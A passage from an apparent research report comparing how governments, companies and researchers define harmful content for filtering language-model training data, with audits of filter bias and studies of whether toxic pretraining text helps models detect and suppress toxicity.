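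This definition is broad because it refers to every relevant law, and what it covers can differ between member states. It also fits training data poorly, because laws against hate speech generally punish people for publishing it or inciting others. A developer who keeps a racist pamphlet in a private corpus may not be breaking them. Possessing child sexual abuse material, however, is an offence. Some companies take the same approach as the EU. According to AIR 2024, Mistral's policies had no specific rules on societal risks such as political manipulation and relied on a general ban on illegal content.

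US federal rules on ideological bias apply to AI models that the government buys. They began with President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, the order targets models with "ideological biases or social agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, called DEI the order's main target.

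The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Both principles concern outputs, and the memo does not ban any kind of training text, though agencies may ask a vendor about pretraining where it affects how factual the answers are. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

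Agencies have since turned the memo into their own instructions. The Department of Energy did so in May 2026 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon followed in October.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government, changed its mind twice about how strict to be. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft required them to ensure compliance. After industry criticism, the final clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports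 that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

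### Three documents under each definition

Three documents that a web crawl might pick up illustrate how much these differences matter. The first is a history of segregation that quotes a slur from a 1950s pamphlet. The second is an essay that calls the author's own government corrupt and argues that the ruling party should lose power. The third is a scientific paper on how a flu virus spreads between mammals.

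The table below applies the written definitions to each document. The entries are interpretations, and the guardrails and the US rules were not designed for training data. The last two rows add filters from earlier in the report that researchers built for training data.

| Definition | Slur quoted in a history book | Criticism of a government | Paper on virus transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and MLCommons | Probably keep | Keep, unless it defames someone | Probably keep, unless it helps to make a weapon |
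| Qwen3Guard | Unclear, perhaps controversial | Keep, unless deliberately false | Probably keep |
| China's standard | Unclear | Remove if it counts as subversion or harms the national image | Probably keep |
| EU "illegal content" | Keep | Keep, unless it breaks a law such as one on defamation | Keep |
| US purchasing rules | No rule on the text | No rule on the text | No rule on the text |
| Mendu and colleagues | Keep as "topical" | Keep, unless it promotes radicalisation | Keep |
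| Biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues | Keep | Keep | Probably remove |

The history book is a problem for definitions that don't distinguish using a slur from quoting one. Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category includes offensive language, with no stated exception for quotations. The Chinese standard lists the promotion of ethnic hatred, which the historian isn't doing, but also discriminatory content, which the pamphlet's words clearly are. Mendu and colleagues' "topical" category avoids the problem. In practice, what happens to the book may depend more on the tool than the definition, because a keyword filter would flag it under any of these definitions.

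The countries differ most sharply on criticism of a government. An essay attacking China's ruling party could fall under three of the first four risks in the Chinese standard, while a similar essay about the French government probably wouldn't fall under any of them. China also has a separate standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET translated a draft of it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), and says its notion of safety includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. The US rules don't restrict the essay about China's ruling party. They would matter only if a model the US government had bought started repeating the essay's opinions unprompted.

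None of the government definitions clearly covers the virus paper. China's list of 31 risks has no entry for biological weapons, although a regulator could try to fit the paper under "endangering national security". O'Brien and colleagues' filter is the most likely to remove it, because a virology paper would easily contain enough of the technical terms on their blocklist. Whether a model learns from such papers therefore depends mostly on voluntary decisions by developers, even though a pandemic would do far more damage than a quoted slur.

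### Why the definitions differ

Legal duties explain much of the pattern. AIR 2024 found that DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's 2023 rules for generative AI. DeepSeek, the only company in the study that served the EU, the US and China, also had one of the longest lists of prohibited uses. A company that must obey several governments can end up combining all their concerns in its policy.

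Liability probably matters too. People sue over intellectual property and privacy, which may be why Meta gave each its own category. Under the GSA clause, a contractor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of an order's value if the government terminates the order for cause. That gives contractors a financial reason to avoid anything that might look like bias, even though "unsolicited ideological content" has no precise meaning.

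Companies also write policies for particular products and customers. It makes sense for a maker of image generators to prohibit fake nudes and for a company that sells only text models to leave them out of its policy. The Office of Management and Budget makes a similar allowance for agencies. It expects truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

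Some differences reflect political aims. CSET links the Chinese standards to leaders' worries about AI output that the Party finds objectionable, and the US order opposes ideas that the Trump administration dislikes. Both governments describe their aims in neutral terms, as "safety" and "unbiased AI". But China's standard tells developers which text to delete before they offer a service to the public, while an American developer can avoid the federal principles by not selling to the government.

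Institutions also focus on the risks they are responsible for. A purchasing office worries about whether officials can rely on a model's answers, and an internet regulator about what the public reads. Neither has much reason to ask whether text about virology is dangerous. Researchers who study catastrophic misuse, who may have no view on swearing, do have reason to ask this.

These demands can conflict. The Office of Management and Budget allows US agencies to ask vendors about changes they made to comply with another government's regulations. A developer that filtered its corpus to meet the Chinese standard might have to tell a US agency, which could then ask whether the model gives neutral answers about China.

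### Would a shared list help?

A shared list would make safety tests easier to compare, and the Qwen team's results show how much this matters. The team tested its largest guardrail on seven English sets of user requests, each labelled using someone else's definition of harm. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
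|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average over all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Average using the better mode for each set | – | 90.0 |

The columns differ only in whether controversial text counted as harmful, and this changed the scores on these three sets by 12 to 15 points. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 90.0 as the headline average, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard would have scored slightly below PolyGuard with either mode fixed for all seven tests. So its apparent lead comes from adjusting the definition to fit each test. That might be fair for a product with adjustable settings, but it makes it hard to tell which guardrail detects harm better.

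A common list could also save money. A company that sells in several countries could label its data once instead of once per regulator, and researchers could reuse each other's labels. AIR 2024 developed its categories partly for this purpose, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned them into a safety test. Comparing policies also exposes gaps. For example, no company policy in the comparison covered harm to workers, although the US government's order at the time did.

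But somebody would have to choose the entries. If the list included every category that any government or company uses, it would contain "disrupting social order", and developers elsewhere would test their models against a category that exists largely for censorship. AIR 2024 warns that covering more risks isn't always better, and gives "subverting state power" as an example. If the list included only the categories everyone accepts, it would cover child sexual abuse material and some crime and privacy violations, but might leave out the virus paper. Either version would also need constant revision. Within about two years, for example, the US government went from an order that listed discrimination among the risks of AI to one that treats diversity programmes as a source of bias.

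A list of categories doesn't determine how to classify each case. Two regulators can both adopt the category "hate speech" and still disagree about whether the history book belongs in it, just as annotators disagree when they share only a short definition. A common list could even make the disagreement harder to notice, because both regulators would report results under the same heading.

Some developers no longer set the definition in advance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels text according to a written policy included in its input, so a school and a newspaper can give it different rules. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses it to look for hidden instructions in citizens' opinions. Adapting the definition to each user is harder with training data, because a developer has to decide what to remove before training, and that decision affects everyone who uses the model.

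Developers could partly solve this problem by agreeing on narrow, descriptive labels, such as "quotes a slur" or "describes how a virus spreads", attaching them to documents once, and letting each developer choose which documents to exclude. Regulators could then see what a developer had removed without first agreeing on what is harmful. But a developer that sells everywhere would still have to pick a single set of exclusions or pay to train several models, and the cheapest choice might be to remove whatever is unacceptable in its strictest large market.

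## What do filters remove in practice, and who is affected?

A developer who adopts an existing filter also adopts its definition of harm, which is usually unwritten. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no standard choice of filter. Among the models they list, five used quality classifiers, four used toxicity classifiers, and three used word lists or similar rules. They ran seven filters on the same web text to see how much the choice matters.

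### Seven filters on the same text

The text came from five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. Software picked out people's names and looked them up in a database built largely from Wikidata, a public data collection linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin the database recorded. The researchers divided these people into Western and "post-colonial", and counted minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

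| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (a toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
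| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The most common matches for the C4 word list were sexual words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". Hatebase is a list of slurs, and its top matches included "slave", "blacks", "dykes" and "married to", so a filter using it would delete a sentence about who an actress was married to.

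The classifiers also flagged different sentences. Dolma's flagged 2,649 and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but they had only about 950 in common, which is 35.8% of the sentences Dolma's flagged and a quarter of those flagged by at least one of the two. Different cut-offs can't explain this, because if one classifier were simply stricter than the other, the larger set would contain nearly all of the smaller one. Dolma's set contained only about 44% of profanity-check's. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, and each of the other two classifiers also flagged most of them (90% for profanity-check and 77% for Dolma's). The three therefore seem to overlap fairly well on the most blatant text and much less on the rest.

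All five word lists and toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women than of Western men, partly because of pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, but it isn't among the five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. For Western men, the occupations looked much the same before and after filtering. A developer who wants to remove pornography may accept this result, and Stranisci and Hardmeier agree that such removals aren't necessarily bad.

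The effect on the overall balance was also small: women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after the C4 word list. Most of the imbalance came from the web pages and from Wikidata, which lists many more men than women. But the experiment probably understates the list's effect on C4. The experiment removed single sentences, whereas Google's researchers dropped the whole page, and it covered only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

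### Quality filters are a poor substitute

The quality classifiers removed far more text than the other filters, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The stricter classifier, trained on pages that Reddit users had upvoted, would raise women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%. The word list lowered women's share, but by much less.

The Wikipedia classifier removed little abusive text, even though abuse rarely reads like an encyclopedia. It removed 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText classifier removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69% of the flagged ones. With both filters, a flagged sentence was more likely to survive than an average sentence, so quality filtering slightly increased the concentration of flagged text. This may be because celebrity gossip, for example,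 reads more like Wikipedia than product listings do. Some flagged sentences were presumably harmless, so keeping them wasn't always a mistake. Still, a developer who relies on a quality filter to remove harmful text probably leaves most of it in.

Quality filters also exclude people for reasons unrelated to harm. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves on an "about" page. Some of the quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, first used for a model called Gopher, removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 17% from psychotherapists' sites. Jewellery designers' pages tend to consist of pictures and short product descriptions. Differences between regions were smaller, from 26% of pages for Northern Europe to 31% for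 East Asia.

### Do filters and guardrails agree?

In their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters with three guardrails, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, which is consistent with how often it flags possible copyright and privacy violations.

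MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, both language models with billions of parameters, each had an agreement score of about 0.50 with the C4 word list. They agreed more with that list, which ignores context, than with Llama Guard. The figure may be lower on ordinary web text, because the researchers' sample contained an unusually large share of sentences that a filter had flagged, many of them for sexual words. Even so, a developer can't assume that a modern guardrail's decisions differ much from those of a keyword filter. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes a comparison by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes in which general-purpose AI systems were inconsistent too.

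The audit also measured how often each system flagged sentences that mention particular groups.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
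| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The HateBERT filter flagged almost nothing. The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people.

The researchers calculated these percentages on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the C4 list would not remove 77% of everything written about transgender people. This description of the sample may not be exact. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The rates are more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how much text a filter removes.

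A higher rate also doesn't prove that a system is biased. If a larger share of the web's text about transgender people is pornographic, a perfectly accurate pornography filter would flag more of it. To tell bias from accurate flagging, researchers would need each system's error rate for each group. In the audit's most extreme result, the C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 6.5% for Western Europeans. Rates this high may come from a batch of near-identical adverts rather than from ordinary writing about Guatemala or Honduras.

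### Would people remove the same sentences?

Two students judged 500 sentences from the audit. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. Taken at face value, these figures mean that only about one in nine of the filters' removals was justified.

That is probably too pessimistic. The researchers chose many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so clear cases of abuse were rarer than in a random sample of flagged text. By comparison, Perspective's precision was 80% on Mendu and colleagues' expert-labelled pages. The audit also had only two annotators, both linguistics undergraduates, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.46, although they gave the same answer 85% of the time).

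Unusually, the researchers also asked annotators whether to remove a sentence, and what harm might come from keeping or removing it, rather than whether it was toxic. Somebody can find a sentence offensive and still want a model to learn from it. The most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 of them, was that it contained practical information. One of these, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, described how people examine warts. Another 54 expressed a political viewpoint that the annotators didn't want to lose.

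The students also sometimes made opposite decisions about similar text. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both sets included adverts. As with the value disagreements described earlier, a more accurate classifier wouldn't settle which reason should take priority.

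### How a word list removes harmless writing

Researchers have known since at least 2021 that filtering can remove more text in some dialects than in others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the word list used to filter C4 removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are estimates, because the researchers assigned dialects with a statistical model trained on tweets.

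The list's original purpose helps explain the losses. Its creators wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, and a user loses very little if the list wrongly blocks a suggestion. In C4, a wrong match removed a whole page from the dataset.

Suppose listed words make up a fraction *p* of somebody's writing and turn up independently of one another. The chance that a page of *n* words contains at least one is then:

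1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an author uses one listed word in every 10,000, a 400-word page has about a 4% chance of deletion, and a 1,400-word page has about a 13% chance. Longer documents are therefore more likely to be deleted even if they use listed words at the same rate. Dodge and colleagues' totals for C4 fit this pattern. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, and the average deleted document was more than three times as long as the average surviving one.

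Suppose another author uses a listed word once in every 1,000 words, perhaps because it is ordinary slang among friends. The filter has a 33% chance of deleting a 400-word page by this author, compared with 4% for the first. Neither has written anything hateful, yet the filter removes one author's pages about eight times as often. Reclaimed slurs make this worse. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) gathered queer slang from glossaries and dictionaries, which described about 15% of the terms as slurs, derogatory or potentially offensive. Matching words against a list doesn't show whether a speaker is using such a term affectionately or as an insult.

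Filters can remove harmless text because of its topic as well as its dialect, since doctors and lawyers also write about sex. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of deleted documents that mentioned lesbian or gay people. About 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. By that count, most of the deletions in the sample were correct, but the list still removed a good deal of harmless writing about gay people.

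### How skewed labels do the same

A toxicity classifier can use context, but it may learn the wrong associations from its training examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this happens.

Abusive people often target minorities, so the names of minorities appear unusually often in toxic comments. Suppose a classifier's training set has 100,000 comments, 10% of them toxic. A thousand comments contain the word "Muslim", and 400 of those are toxic. Even if every label is correct, the classifier can lower its error by raising the toxicity score of any text that contains "Muslim". A page listing a mosque's opening hours then starts with a higher score than a page listing a library's. If the cut-off is low enough, the filter deletes only the mosque's page. A language model trained on the remaining text gets fewer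 harmless examples of the word.

Labels can also be wrong. Annotators who don't know African American English sometimes mistake it for abuse, and a classifier trained on their labels will repeat the mistake. More context or a bigger classifier would help with the mosque page but might not help here, because the classifier would still be learning from incorrect labels.

Both problems can affect the final model. Xu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. One of their methods, which used a toxicity classifier to steer the model's output, made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. This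 method changes how a model generates text, not its pretraining data, so it is only indirect evidence about filters.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents that Perspective scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off left 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Filtering made predictions worse for every kind of text they tested, but more so for African American English than for White-aligned English. Predictions also worsened more for text about actresses than for text about male actors, although the model trained on unfiltered data had predicted both equally well.

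These models are small by today's standards, and few developers would discard 78% of their data to reduce toxicity. More recent but less direct evidence comes from Veloso and colleagues, who compared billion-parameter models trained on different mixes of data. The models that showed the least anti-queer bias on a standard test tended to be worse at predicting real sentences with queer slang. The mixes differed in many ways, so filtering may not be the cause. But a developer who checks a model only for insults about a group could easily miss that it handles the group's language badly.

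### Why filter anyway?

Filters also reduce toxic output, as developers intend. Welbl and colleagues gave each model harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. With the unfiltered model, there was a 44% chance that Perspective would score at least one continuation as toxic. Mild filtering, which kept 85% of the documents, reduced this to 28%, and the strictest filtering reduced it to 17%. Human raters confirmed that toxicity fell, though Perspective overestimated how toxic the filtered models still were. A large share of its remaining high scores were false positives, often on text that contained the word "gay".

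Filtering can also benefit the people whose writing it removes. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African American English as prompts, filtering reduced the average toxicity that human raters found in the continuations from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The samples were small, with 100 continuations per condition, but the result suggests that a filtered model may insult some users less while predicting their language less well.

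Filters also miss a lot, which is a reason to improve them rather than give them up. Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1% of C4 as toxic even though the word list had already filtered it. The list seems to have worked against pornography, since toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of their Common Crawl sample but only 0.5% of C4. Toxic pages about hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. The two samples don't contain the same pages, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test, but it gives no sign that the list reduced hateful text, which people can write without using rude words.

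Some current filters set the cut-off more simply. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a toxicity classifier for nine languages, which the developers used to remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. A fixed percentage stops the filter from removing a far larger share of one language than another just because their scores are distributed differently. But it also removes 5% of documents when far fewer are harmful. Mendu and colleagues classed 3.9% of FineWeb, the source of the English text for Apertus, as toxic. By their definition, 22% of the English documents removed would not be toxic even if the classifier ranked them perfectly. In a language where only 1% of documents were toxic, the figure would be 80%.

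### Separating discussion of harm from harm itself

Mendu and colleagues tried to reduce both missed harmful text and wrongly flagged harmless text with a classifier called HarmFormer. It handles passages of up to 1,024 tokens, far longer than the sentences that most toxicity classifiers were built for. For each of five kinds of harm, it labels a page as safe, topical (the page only discusses the harm) or toxic.

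Training HarmFormer required far more labelled pages than experts could provide, so the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label them. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and refined them until its labels matched those of experts reasonably well. They trained HarmFormer on about 253,000 of the pages GPT-4o labelled. The table shows how well HarmFormer identified toxic pages.

| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
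|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological, such as misinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Toxic in any category | 0.88 | 0.81 |

HarmFormer's overall figures are good, but its results on hate and violence are poor. It identified fewer than half of the toxic pages in that category, and about four in ten of the pages it put there didn't belong. A developer who wants to remove every toxic page can ignore some of these mistakes, because HarmFormer may have caught a hateful page under a different category. Other mistakes still matter a lot, especially the false alarms on news reports.

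HarmFormer may also do worse in practice than the table suggests. The researchers compared its answers with GPT-4o's labels, which are sometimes wrong. Against expert labels for hate and violence, GPT-4o's precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.61. HarmFormer's precision would probably also be lower on a real crawl, where toxic pages are rarer. On a separate public set of short texts, its precision fell to 0.64, although its recall was 0.84. Perspective's precision on the same set was 0.82 and its recall 0.55, so HarmFormer caught much more harmful text but raised more false alarms.

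A developer can use a classifier like HarmFormer differently for different kinds of harm. It would be reasonable to delete the pages it marks as pornography or as encouraging self-harm, since it is usually right about those, and to send suspected hate to a slower, more careful check.

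## Do models learn to recognise and avoid harm by seeing it?

Even with a perfect filter, a developer would have to decide whether to delete the toxic pages it found. Welbl and colleagues showed that deleting them makes a model less toxic, but they tested models straight after pretraining, and the assistants people use have also been through post-training. Some researchers argue that training on harmful text helps a model distinguish it from other text, which makes it easier to suppress in post-training. These are separate claims, because a model could get better at recognising harm without getting better at avoiding it.

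### Recognising toxicity

The evidence on recognition goes back to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective and removed those that scored above a cut-off, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

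To measure toxic generation, they gave each model prompts likely to draw out abuse and counted how many of its continuations Perspective scored as highly toxic. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model, training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples of offensive and hateful text, and then tested it on new examples. Every model got the same fine-tuning, so they attribute any remaining differences to pretraining.

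The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text and were the worst at identifying toxicity. Models trained with the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, identified it best on every test set. Filtering at a cut-off of 0.3, which discarded 39% of C4, also caused a 2.7% fall in average scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. Removing the least toxic 8% of documents raised those scores by 1.7%.

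Heavy filtering also leaves a model less text to train on, which could make it worse at everything. But the inverse filter removed text too, so this can't explain its results. The explanation also doesn't fit another of the team's experiments, in which they removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile.

| Source removed | Text remaining | Change in toxicity identification | Change in toxic generation |
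|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 81% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 85% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Books | 93% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 93% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 73% | −1.9% | −2.1% |

Removing code, which made up nearly a fifth of the training text, did not make the model worse at identifying toxic text. Removing books did, although they made up only 7%. Books and web pages had the highest concentrations of text that Perspective scores as toxic, so the content of the removed text seems to matter more than the amount.

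The effects on identification are small, however. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the model trained on the whole Pile scored 90.8 and the one trained without books scored 90.3. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so any single difference of that size might be noise, although the same pattern appeared on all four test sets. Fine-tuning every model on labelled examples probably also hid part of the gap by helping the weaker models catch up.

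Exposure to toxic text seems to help models recognise it, but the models that recognised it better also tended to produce more of it. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers should pretrain models to identify toxicity well and rely on later methods to curb toxic output. They didn't test whether those methods would work better on a model that had trained on more toxic text.

### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

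Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They expected toxic text to help because of how language models seem to represent concepts.

As a model processes text, it converts each token into a long list of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions in the space of these numbers. If toxicity has such a direction, researchers can make the model's output less toxic by pushing its activations the opposite way, a technique known as steering. But models represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Pushing away from toxicity then also pushes away from any concept that shares part of its direction.

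Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. For a feature *i* (a concept or pattern that the model represents), it is:

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

Each *v* is a direction scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as hard to separate as identical ones. Pushing the activations away from one feature would push them towards the other.

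Suppose toxicity's closest neighbour is informal speech, with an overlap of 0.8. Moving the activations ten units away from toxicity also moves them eight units away from informal speech, so the model might stop both insulting people and joking. With an overlap of 0.2, the activations would move only two units away from informal speech.

Some overlap is unavoidable when *N* features share a smaller number of dimensions, *M*. However the model arranges the directions, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least:

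√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*))

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8 / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. One feature can have a lower value if others have higher ones. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a feature's entanglement depends on how common the feature is in the training data.

They checked this on tiny language models with four dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources, each able to produce four distinct sequences, giving 12 features in total. They varied the amount of data from one source and trained ten models for each amount. Features from the other two sources had an average entanglement of around 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum. Features from the varied source were more entangled than that when its data was scarce, but their entanglement fell towards the same level as its data increased.

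By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text might represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps heavily with the directions for more common concepts. Adding toxic text should then make toxicity easier to isolate, and so easier to suppress without damaging the rest of the model.

Other work supports parts of this theory. Li and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who linked how often facts appear in pretraining data to whether models represent them along clear directions. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that models become steerable at different points in training for different concepts, as those concepts become easier to separate inside the model. It did not vary how common each concept was, so it supports the link between separation and steering but not the link between frequency and separation.

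### Adding text from 4chan

To test the idea on real language, Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each mix.

As in the earlier study, models trained on more toxic text were better at identifying toxicity, this time without fine-tuning. The researchers also looked for signs of a clearer toxicity direction in two of the models. For each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's activations whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25% 4chan text than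 for the model with none. The difference was larger among the heads with the most accurate classifiers, which are the heads that matter for steering.

They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic text. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers tried to reduce toxicity with a written instruction to be respectful, and with three strengths of steering applied to 30 attention heads. The last column for each model shows its prediction error on ordinary web text, a rough measure of general ability (lower is better).

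| Correction | Clean model: ToxiGen | RealToxicity | Error | 10% 4chan model: ToxiGen | RealToxicity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

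Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score fell to 16.3, less than half the clean model's 36.3, and its general ability barely changed. The written instruction, which takes almost no effort to add, had almost no effect on the clean model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but nearly halved that of the model trained on 4chan.

Few commercial assistants depend on steering, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. Li and colleagues tried both supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

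| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicity | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The benefit is large for preference training but tiny for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score by about 12 points and the clean model's by only 2, but most of the 12-point drop made up for the 10% model's higher starting score. General ability hardly suffered, with the error rising from 2.71 to 2.73 at a 10% share.

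With both methods, the benefit levelled off at a share of 10% to 15% and shrank above that. Steering worked best at 10%. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% for other models, and say that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment.

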